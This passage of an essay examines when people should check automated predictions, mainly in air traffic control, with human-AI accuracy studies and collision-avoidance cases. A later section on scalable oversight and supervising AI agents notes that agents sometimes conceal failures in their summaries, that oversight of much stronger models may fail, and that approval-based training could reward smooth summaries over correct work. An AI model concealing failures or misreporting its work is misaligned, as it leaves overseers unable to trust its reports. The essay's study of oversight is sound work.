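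Under the rule, whether to check also depends on whether the tool gives a warning. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the tool misses 5 conflicts among the 9,707 pairs for which it gives no warning. Even a check that caught every miss would prevent an average loss of only about 5 per pair, which is less than its cost of 6. But if all five misses are among the 707 pairs that remain after excluding the 9,000 distant ones, then 0.7% of those pairs are missed conflicts, and a check that catches half of them prevents an average loss of 35 per pair. The controller should then check those 707 pairs and leave the rest, provided there is good evidence that the distant pairs contain no misses. Pérez-Castán and colleagues' list of "situations of interest" is one way to show a controller which pairs are close.

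For warnings, the costs are reversed. An unnecessary turn after a false alarm costs 200, while dismissing a correct warning costs 10,000. About 68% of the warnings are false, so a check that recognises 90% of the false ones saves an average of 122 per warning. If the controller also dismisses 1% of the real conflicts, the check costs 36 and is well worth making. If the controller dismisses 5% of them, the cost rises to 166, and it would be better to act on every warning.

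### How often people correct errors and how often they add them

The values of *d* and *f* above are made up, but both can be measured. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collected data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The counts show how often the final decision was right when the AI was wrong, and how often it was wrong when the AI was right. The last two columns of this table, calculated from those counts, correspond to *d* and *f*.

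| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
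| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

The radiologists in the knee study corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The AI gave four correct answers for every wrong one, so the radiologists added more errors (249) than they corrected (203), and their final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. The endoscopists looking for colorectal lesions caught a smaller share of errors but rarely rejected a correct answer. They corrected 1,199 errors and added 424.

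Campagner and colleagues work out when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the two always keep an answer they agree on, their final decision differs from the AI's only when the human prevails in a disagreement. The pair is therefore more accurate than the AI if the human is right in more than half of those cases. Similarly, the pair is more accurate than the human if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements where the human gives way. The first condition is the same as the decision rule above when checking takes no time or effort and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

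In three of the seven studies, the final decisions were more accurate than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI alone did best. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That could be true, but part of the explanation is that a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. If the radiologists had corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, they would have improved an AI that was right less than 77% of the time and made a more accurate one worse. For the endoscopists in the colorectal study, the break-even point is 88%.

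The seven studies also differed in their tasks and participants, and five of them used a simulated AI. Counting errors gives a missed injury the same weight as a false alarm. Leaving aside the time it took, the radiologists' check of the knee scans would have been worthwhile despite the lower accuracy if avoiding one of the AI's errors were worth about 23% more than avoiding one of the errors the radiologists added.

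### Accuracy in the present situation

The *p* in the rule should be the error rate for the operator's current situation, because an average can hide large differences between situations. Suppose the tool that is wrong once in 500 predictions makes 5% of its predictions when aircraft are avoiding storms. It is wrong 3% of the time then and about once in 2,000 predictions otherwise. In storms, even a check that corrects a fifth of the errors prevents an average loss of 60, ten times its cost. In steady traffic, a perfect check would prevent an average loss of 5, which is less than its cost. A controller who used the average error rate would check too often on calm days and might check too little in storms.

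A tool can also help by giving a confidence level for each prediction. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. But calibration isn't enough to help the controller choose which predictions to check. A tool that is wrong once in 500 predictions would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every one a confidence of 99.8%. Confidence also has to be lower for the wrong predictions than for the right ones.

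*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested people with advice from AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For every 0.1 increase in this measure, people's accuracy with the AI rose by about 2 percentage points relative to the better of the person alone and the AI alone. So a developer can make a tool's errors easier to catch without making the tool more accurate.

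Some developers want a tool to learn where it is unreliable. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) describe Cognitive Shadow, a system that learns from experts' decisions and estimates its own reliability from the features of the situation. They haven't yet tested whether it helps people in their surveillance task, but 35 participants, mostly students, have done the task without it to provide a baseline and training data. They classified objects as friendly, uncertain or suspect and were right 81% of the time. Depending on the scenario, they missed 25% to 40% of the suspect objects, usually by choosing a less threatening category. A system trained on these decisions might learn to make the same mistakes, and its users would then be unlikely to catch them.

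### Mistakes that people and software share

Even an operator with separate evidence may make the same mistakes as the tool. Suppose the tool misses 5 conflicts out of 100 and a controller working alone misses 20. If both have trouble with strong winds, the controller's 20 misses may include all five of the tool's, rather than the one expected by chance. The controller would still find 80% of all conflicts, but *d* would be zero. Testers therefore have to measure *d* on the tool's own errors, not with a test of general skill.

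Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse how shared errors limit what people can gain from an AI when they don't know how good it is. In their model, a person and an AI each make an estimate of the same quantity, with some random error. If the person knew exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, almost any new information in them would help. Without this knowledge, the person can be sure of an improvement only if

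γ < δ · *V*

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, a measure of how strongly they tend to go in the same direction. δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and *V* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. People who are better at the task can tolerate less covariance between their errors and the AI's. If δ is 0.5, someone whose estimates are 40% noise can tolerate a γ of just under 0.2, while an expert with only 10% noise can tolerate just under 0.05.

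Byun and Wilder then compared the errors that people and language models made on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the two sets of errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently eliminate it.

People's judgments can still contain a lot of information that an AI lacks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) used 3,957 items from eight datasets of tasks relevant to AI safety. The AI alone was right about 65.3% of them. Committees of people working without AI help were right about another 12.7%, over a third of the AI's errors. Anyone who always knew whether to believe the committee or the AI would have been right 78% of the time. In practice, people who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors, and automatic methods for deciding whom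 to believe did not consistently improve accuracy across tasks.

A service should therefore measure *d* with the tool's answer on the screen, if that is how operators will do the checks.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Measuring *d* and *f* takes time, so operators may want to rely on average results from experiments instead. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed differences in standard deviations to make different tasks comparable. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

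The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
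| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The AI had the same error rate in both tasks, so people must have been better at correcting its errors, or less likely to overrule its correct answers, when identifying birds.

This seems to support leaving a tool unchecked if it is more accurate than its operators, but the argument is weaker than it first appears. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a controller with a conflict tool. However, the averages mostly treat all mistakes as equally serious, and the experiments varied enormously. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that there was no loss when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

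Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases and never revealed the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that revealed them. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 when people saw explanations but no correct answers. When people saw both, the combination did better by 0.3, though this estimate rests on only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. No experiment had varied whether people saw the correct answers, so other differences between the studies might explain the change.

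Air traffic control may be a hard place to learn, because a controller who turns an aircraft after a warning never finds out whether the two aircraft would otherwise have come too close.

A philosophical reply, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), argues that when a human and an AI together outperform either one alone, this is one sign among several that their way of working together is reliable. Whether people are justified in believing the outputs also depends on the track record of that way of working and the practices around it. On this view, an air traffic service shouldn't decide whether to keep a check solely on whether an experiment found a gain in accuracy.

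The loss persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step and call for larger independent audits.

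In the new analysis, people and AI did better on both comparisons when they divided the work. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to tell. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such experiments may differ in other ways, so dividing the work may not be the cause. For the conflict tool, dividing the work would mean that the software handles the 9,000 distant pairs alone and the controller judges the close ones, instead of nominally checking all 10,000.

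## How to keep human checking effective

Once an air traffic service has decided which predictions its controllers should check, it has to make sure that the checks catch errors. In the decision rule, this means raising *d*, the share of the tool's errors that a check corrects, without raising *f*, the share of correct predictions that controllers override, or adding much time. Several measures can help, and the service can also give part of the checking to a second piece of software.

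### Judging first

The simplest measure is to have the operator record a judgment before the display shows the system's prediction. People who see an answer first tend to move their own judgment towards it, so their agreement adds little evidence that the prediction is correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this order for people who supervise AI agents, partly because it leaves a record for later study.

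In all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, clinicians made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. They then corrected between 29% and 86% of the AI's errors, so judging first doesn't guarantee a good check on its own. The studies also can't show how much judging first helped, because none had a group that saw the AI's answer first.

*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke) describes one way this measure can fail. The person and the software still analyse the case separately, so when the prediction appears, the person has to work out possible reasons for it while anchored to their own first answer. A controller who has just decided that two aircraft need no attention might explain away a correct warning about them. The paper is based on earlier research and presents no new data.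 It also discusses software that is involved earlier in the process, such as a "reflection machine" that questions users about their analysis, or a display that gives evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any.

Judging first is difficult with a conflict tool, because the warning itself reveals the prediction, and delaying it would use up part of the decision window. The service could instead use the list of close pairs and hide each predicted distance until the controller enters an estimate. At 20 seconds a pair, a list of 12 would take four of the six minutes available in the earlier example. Three pairs picked at random would take one minute. Controllers in a hurry may type any number to reveal the distance. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

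### Showing confidence and the deciding facts

A display can also help operators see which predictions to check. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while the others saw its confidence, updated continually. Pilots who saw the updated confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Stalls are better evidence than a trust score because the aid was meant to prevent such outcomes.

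A confidence figure is misleading if the software underestimates its errors. When speeds are typically off by 12 knots, the earlier prediction of 5.7 miles carries about a 28% chance of a conflict. If the tool's designers assumed a typical error of 3 knots, the tool would report about 1%, and the controller would not check the prediction.

It is therefore safer to show the facts that decide the case as well. In this case, the display would show the 480 knots used in the prediction beside the 492 knots measured by radar. A controller can quickly see the difference and apply the rule of thumb for speed differences. Unlike a confidence figure, the measured speed is also separate evidence.

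Even a good display can end up directing the operator. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) used a diagram that surrounded a selected aircraft with a ring of possible headings and coloured those that would lead to a conflict. Several controllers said afterwards that they had felt "driven" by it, had become reactive, and had cut short their own assessment of conflicts when busy.

### Dividing the flights

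Another measure is to give the software full control of some flights and the controller full control of the rest. The controller then has fewer decisions to check and keeps practising on real traffic. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles aircraft above 24,500 feet over the Benelux countries and part of Germany, is developing such a system. Its controllers took part in the simulator experiments reported in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025).

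In the first experiment, six controllers handled 104 flights over an hour and a half and could hand any flight to the software or take it back. The software kept its own flights apart, but the controller had to resolve every "mixed" conflict between a software-controlled flight and one of the controller's own. Most of the controllers ignored the suggested division of flights, and all six typically had at least half of the flights under software control. One was surprised by a mixed conflict involving an automated flight surrounded by other automated flights. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) discuss this experiment and suspect that delegated flights drop out of controllers' mental picture of the traffic.

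Handing half of the flights to the software removes much less than half of the controller's checking. If 20 aircraft are split evenly, there are 190 pairs. The software steers both aircraft in 45 of them, the controller steers both in another 45, and each steers one aircraft in the remaining 100. The controller is still responsible for those mixed pairs, which leaves 145 pairs to check.

The second experiment compared two ways of dividing flights, to find one with fewer mixed conflicts. Fourteen controllers worked through the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, with about half of the flights permanently assigned to the software. In one run, flights were divided by traffic flow. The software got flights that changed altitude by less than 5,000 feet, plus all arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. For the other run, de Rooij simulated the traffic in advance, found pairs of flights that would come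 near each other, and assigned both flights in each pair to either the software or the controller.

Controllers measured the future distance between about 18 pairs in both runs, but fewer of those pairs were mixed under the division by interaction. Eight of the 14 controllers got a last-minute conflict alert under the division by flow, and none did under the division by interaction. The main cause was that the software brought Amsterdam arrivals down later than the agreements between neighbouring control centres require, which put them in the way of a westbound flight. Controllers know those agreements and would not expect an aircraft there. Most controllers preferred the division by interaction.

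Eye tracking showed that controllers looked mainly at their own flights, especially in the division by interaction. This is the measure's purpose, but it means nobody should count on controllers to notice the software's mistakes, so the flights under software control need separate evidence of safety.

The experiment had no run in which controllers handled all the traffic, so it can't show whether dividing the flights makes checking better than it was before. Twenty-five minutes was also too short to show whether it preserves skill. Dividing the flights reduced efficiency slightly. In 127 cases, a flight's distance differed by at least half a mile depending on whether the software or the controller handled it, and in 109 of those the flight was longer under the controller.

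### Switching automation on and off with workload

Some designers prefer to vary the division of work over time. The automation switches on when the operator is overloaded and off when the load falls, so the operator regularly works manually.

Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, tried this with eight people in a simplified simulation. The participants also had to keep a gauge's pointer within limits. Poor scores on the gauge, a sign of overload, switched the automation on, and good scores switched it off. The automation did one of four jobs: gathering information, analysing it, recommending decisions, or taking over aircraft near the airport.

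Participants perceived the traffic best with the aid that gathered information. After the aid that recommended decisions switched off, they landed fewer aircraft than after the aids that gathered or analysed information, perhaps because they needed time to get back to finding conflicts themselves. Gauge scores were also worse while the software was analysing information or recommending decisions. Poor scores kept the automation on, so an aid that lowers them can prolong its own use, and the aid that recommended decisions stayed on the longest.

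These results are only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and a simplified task. But there is another reason to be careful with recommendations that appear under pressure. Westin's controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice they received in busy traffic, compared with 57.0% in light traffic, and Westin suspects that they were not evaluating it fully. An aid that recommends turns only in busy traffic would do so when controllers are least likely to look for a mistake. If a service wants automation to vary with workload, it is safer to vary the automation of information gathering than of recommendations.

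### Practice without the aid, and planted errors

Bainbridge recommended regular manual work to keep skills from fading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who supervise AI agents, but don't say how much practice is enough. Manual practice is easiest to schedule in quiet traffic, but controllers also need a simulator to practice with storms and climbing aircraft, where the tool is weakest and which steady flights on a calm day don't include. A simulator can also replay a scenario without the turn the controller ordered and show whether the two aircraft would have come too close, which the controller never finds out in real traffic.

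Planted errors give operators a reason to keep checking and show whether their checks work. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had seen the aid fail once at the start. That effect lasted for a two-hour session, but an air traffic service would need it to last for years.

Suppose a controller sees 50 predictions a shift and the tool is wrong once in 500. The controller meets a real error about once in ten shifts. If the service planted one error per shift, errors would be 11 times as common, and after 40 shifts the service would have 40 results. If the controller caught 30 of the planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 60% and 86%. That estimate is rough, but collecting as many results from real errors would take about 400 shifts.

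A controller could act on a planted error and turn a real aircraft. A service can avoid this by planting errors only in simulated or recorded traffic, but controllers then know they are in a test. Operators may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge staff. Operators who expect that have good reason to reject any prediction that looks odd, so they catch more errors but also override more correct predictions.

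### Advice in the controller's own style

Several projects have instead tried to make the software solve conflicts the way the individual controller would. Westin calls the degree of match "strategic conformance" and tested it with sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, a few of them trainees. The controllers first solved a series of simulated conflicts by hand. About two weeks later they saw the same conflicts, rotated and with new place names, along with advice that supposedly came from a computer. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but workable solution.

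Controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice that matched their own solution and 56.6% of the advice that did not. They responded to matching advice in 4.9 seconds on average, a second faster than to other advice. None reported recognising the matching advice as their own, and they rejected a quarter of it. A later analysis suggests one reason is that controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to send an aircraft in front of or behind another, but not in details such as the exact heading.

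The MAHALO project (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) followed this up with machine learning. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) summarises its trials with 35 working controllers in two European countries. The researchers recorded how each controller solved conflicts and trained a model on the data. They compared advice fitted to the individual, advice fitted to the group's average, and advice optimised without regard to either. They also varied whether the display showed the advised path alone, with a diagram, or with a diagram and text.

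Controllers responded better to advice that was closer to the distance they personally liked to keep between aircraft. Fitting the advice to the group's average had no benefit. The more transparent displays had no overall effect on responses, but they helped controllers compare the advice with their own preference. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that transparency isn't required as long as the system is "doing the right thing".

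That conclusion works for acceptance but not for checking, because the purpose of a check is to find out whether the system is doing the right thing. All of the advice in Westin's experiment was workable, and the controllers had been told that it would always solve the conflict. They had no unsafe advice to catch and little reason to look for any. Their acceptance rate is compatible with checks that stayed as good as before or got much worse. In this made-up example, 50 of 1,000 pieces of advice are unsafe:

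| Advice | Safe advice accepted | Unsafe advice accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not matched to the controller | 57% | 10 of 50 | 55% |
| Matched, checks as good as before | 75% | 10 of 50 | 72% |
| Matched, checks worse | 75% | 20 of 50 | 73% |

Acceptance differs by one percentage point between the last two rows, although twice as many unsafe turns get through in the last row. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with some unsafe advice, including some in the controller's own style.

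Training a model to match one controller's decisions might well make its advice harder for that controller to check. The model can reproduce the controller's blind spots, and a mistake the controller would also have made looks sensible to them. Westin recognises part of this risk, warning that personalised systems can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform.

Matching is still useful because it can make controllers less likely to reject sound advice that looks unfamiliar. But Cocchioni and colleagues advise against software that only imitates the controller. They want it to look for the best solution, take the controller's preferences into account where it can, and explain any departure from them. Such a departure is also a natural point for the controller to check the advice. The controllers seem to want to check, since CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air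 traffic control systems* reports that they were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its outputs without inspecting them first.

### Checking by a second system

A second predictor can check all 190 pairs at once and doesn't get tired. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Take the earlier example of a tool that examines 10,000 pairs, misses 5 of 100 conflicts and gives 198 false alarms. Suppose the service adds a second tool of the same quality and warns the controller whenever either tool finds a conflict.

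| Second tool | Conflicts missed by both | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| Errors unrelated to the first tool's | 0.25 on average | 392 | 20% |
| Shares four of the five misses and half of the false alarms | 4 | 297 | 24% |
| Makes exactly the same errors | 5 | 198 | 32% |

If the two tools' errors are unrelated, adding the second tool removes nearly all of the misses but doubles the false alarms. In the third row, it finds one more conflict but gives the controller 50% more false alarms. Two tools that use the same wind forecast could easily be in the third row, or in the last row, where their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

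Having separate teams build the two tools is not enough to prevent this. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. For the conflict tool, giving the second predictor different data, such as measured speeds instead of forecast ones, would help more.

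AI safety researchers study a related approach called scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't fully check alone. One version uses a critic, an AI that looks for faults in another AI's output and reports them to a human judge. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise computer code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

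Oversight may stop working when the supervised AI is much more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different abilities play games in which one tries to catch or out-argue the other. They estimated that oversight of a system 400 points stronger, on a rating scale like the one used in chess, would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate and 10% of the time when the task was to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code. Because these estimates come from games between models, we can infer little from them about a human judge with good outside evidence, but they suggest that success varies greatly with the task.

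Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Byun and Wilder found that people's errors are correlated with the models' too, so a human judge may agree with an AI and its critic when all three are wrong.

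A critic, a second program that checks the first system's output for errors, is most useful when it points to something the controller can verify. For example, a controller can confirm in a few seconds that the prediction used 480 knots while the radar shows 492. If the warning is only "This turn is unsafe", the controller can't tell which program is right. Before relying on a critic, a service should test it on real errors made by the first system and count how many of them controllers catch with and without it.

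### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps on one task, so its supervisor, like the controller, has too many predictions to check, and they are less orderly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action. It proposes having people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also proposes reviewing actions in batches and using other AI to help. Supervisors can also begin their work before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that developers anticipate failures, configure agents to avoid particular mistakes and revise plans before any code runs.

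Mitchell and colleagues give the most detailed list of proposals, in a position paper that draws on earlier research. They have not tested the proposals together. They mainly argue that supervising agents erodes the attention and skill that supervision needs. Some of their evidence is indirect, such as a study of people writing essays with AI rather than supervising agents.

Several of the proposals are versions of the measures above: judging first, planted errors and regular work without AI. Others change what the supervisor sees. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the supervisor can see how they fit. Software could check whatever needs no judgment before the supervisor reviews the rest. Before a consequential step, the agent could stop and offer alternatives, or the interface could prompt the supervisor to state the assumption behind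 the approval.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers also provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and share long jobs among several people. They would not let anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved supervise it, and they would drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. These changes don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired, whereas an on-screen question partly does. If the question appears at every step, it also becomes one more thing to click through. It therefore makes sense to reduce the number of approvals first and add questions only to those that remain.

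An employer could check whether supervision is getting worse by looking for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complicated. Neither pattern is proof, since a supervisor may have learned what to look for, as Anthropic believes its experienced users have. Planting errors in the agent's work would help to show whether the supervisor still catches them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, because agents sometimes conceal failures.

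Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and someone has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They say better explanations and logs are necessary but won't solve the problem alone, because someone still needs the time and skill to use them. To those who think better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary, they respond that nobody has demonstrated such AI yet, and that training on people's approval could make matters worse. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour smooth summaries over correct work.

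The same problem affects the Singapore document's rule that would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. If reliability is judged by past approvals, an agent can gain more autonomy because its supervisors have stopped checking. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as audits of a random sample of the agent's work by people who did not approve it.

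## What full autonomy has done in real-time systems

Recording a first judgment, comparing measured speeds and consulting a second program all take time, and some decisions have to be made too quickly for any of them. Two airliners may be half a minute from colliding when the last warning sounds. A trading program can make more than a thousand trades a second. A fighter pilot may be unconscious when the aircraft has to pull up. In these cases, someone has to decide in advance whether the system's output should take effect without a human check. Engineers have made that choice in aviation, missile defence, share trading and urban railways, with very different results.

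### Collision avoidance between airliners

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives airliners a last defence against mid-air collisions that works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and tracks their distance and altitude. It estimates the time until two aircraft collide by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. For two aircraft flying at 8 miles a minute on perpendicular tracks towards the same point, the closing speed is 8√2, or 11.3 miles a minute. When they are 6.6 miles apart, the estimate is 35 seconds.

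When the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects a possible collision at cruising altitude, the pilots first hear only "traffic, traffic". If the threat continues, about 15 seconds later TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

Pilots should respond to the instruction within five seconds. Climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, they gain about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. A 20-second check before responding would reduce that to 250 feet. The rules now require pilots to follow the instruction at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is close to full autonomy, even though a pilot moves the controls. On some Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre.

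The rules were less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers approached each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet on nearly perpendicular tracks, like the pair in the earlier example, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

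| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the pilot complies | TCAS: "climb"; the crew has just begun to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller misses | |
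| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, and all 71 people on board died. Either the controller or TCAS would probably have prevented the collision if it had been the only source of instructions. The aircraft would have been about 1,100 feet apart if the Tupolev had obeyed the controller while the Boeing stayed level, and at least that far apart if the Boeing had obeyed TCAS while the Tupolev climbed or stayed level.

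The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The controller couldn't see the instructions TCAS had given either crew.

The Zurich controller was also working without his usual safeguards. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen, with nothing to show it was missing, and had cut off the main telephone lines. He was covering two workstations because his colleague was resting, a night-time practice that the managers had tolerated for years. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert more than two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

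The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website. Giving TCAS priority in the last half minute makes sense because it coordinates the two aircraft and has fresher data than the controller. The BFU also recommended that Zurich's radar display update at least every eight seconds. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one of the aircraft does the opposite of what it was told.

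The danger of conflicting instructions was known before the accident. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing its *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) when the aircraft collided. The bulletin describes an earlier incident in which a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. The problem recurred after the new rule was introduced. Squawk7777 (2013), a member of a pilots' forum, posted a summary of the Swiss investigation of a 2011 near-collision close to Bern. One crew followed TCAS at first, then obeyed the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 miles horizontally of each other.

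TCAS also doesn't issue these instructions close to the ground. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Controllers had seen warnings at least 20 seconds before the collision and tried to alert both aircraft, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, can also tell aircraft to turn, and its developers want it to give fewer false alarms when aircraft fly close together.

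### Pulling up a fighter jet

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft without requiring the pilot's approval. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

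A jet diving at 480 knots and 45 degrees needs about 1,450 feet of altitude to pull out at 5 g. If it is 2,600 feet above the ground, the pull-up has to start within about two seconds, which leaves no time to roll upright first. An alert pilot could start the pull-up in time, but nobody could examine and approve a prediction first.

The system deliberately waits this long because its designers put doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way ahead of preventing the crash. If it pulled up earlier, it would interrupt low flying that pilots had under control, giving them good reason to switch it off. Because it acts at the last moment, it mostly takes over from pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Defence Blog notes that it also has an override.

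Popular Science reports that the system saved two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. In one case, it acted at about 2,600 feet. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, credits it with 12 saves and 13 pilots' lives. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The counts may differ because they date from different times. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

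Both counts come from organisations that developed the system. A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't confirm the 98%. But the saves are fairly convincing, since an unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance of recovering without help. The delay in fitting the system also did harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two F-16 pilots who flew into the sea or the ground in late 2014, just as the Air Force was beginning the retrofit.

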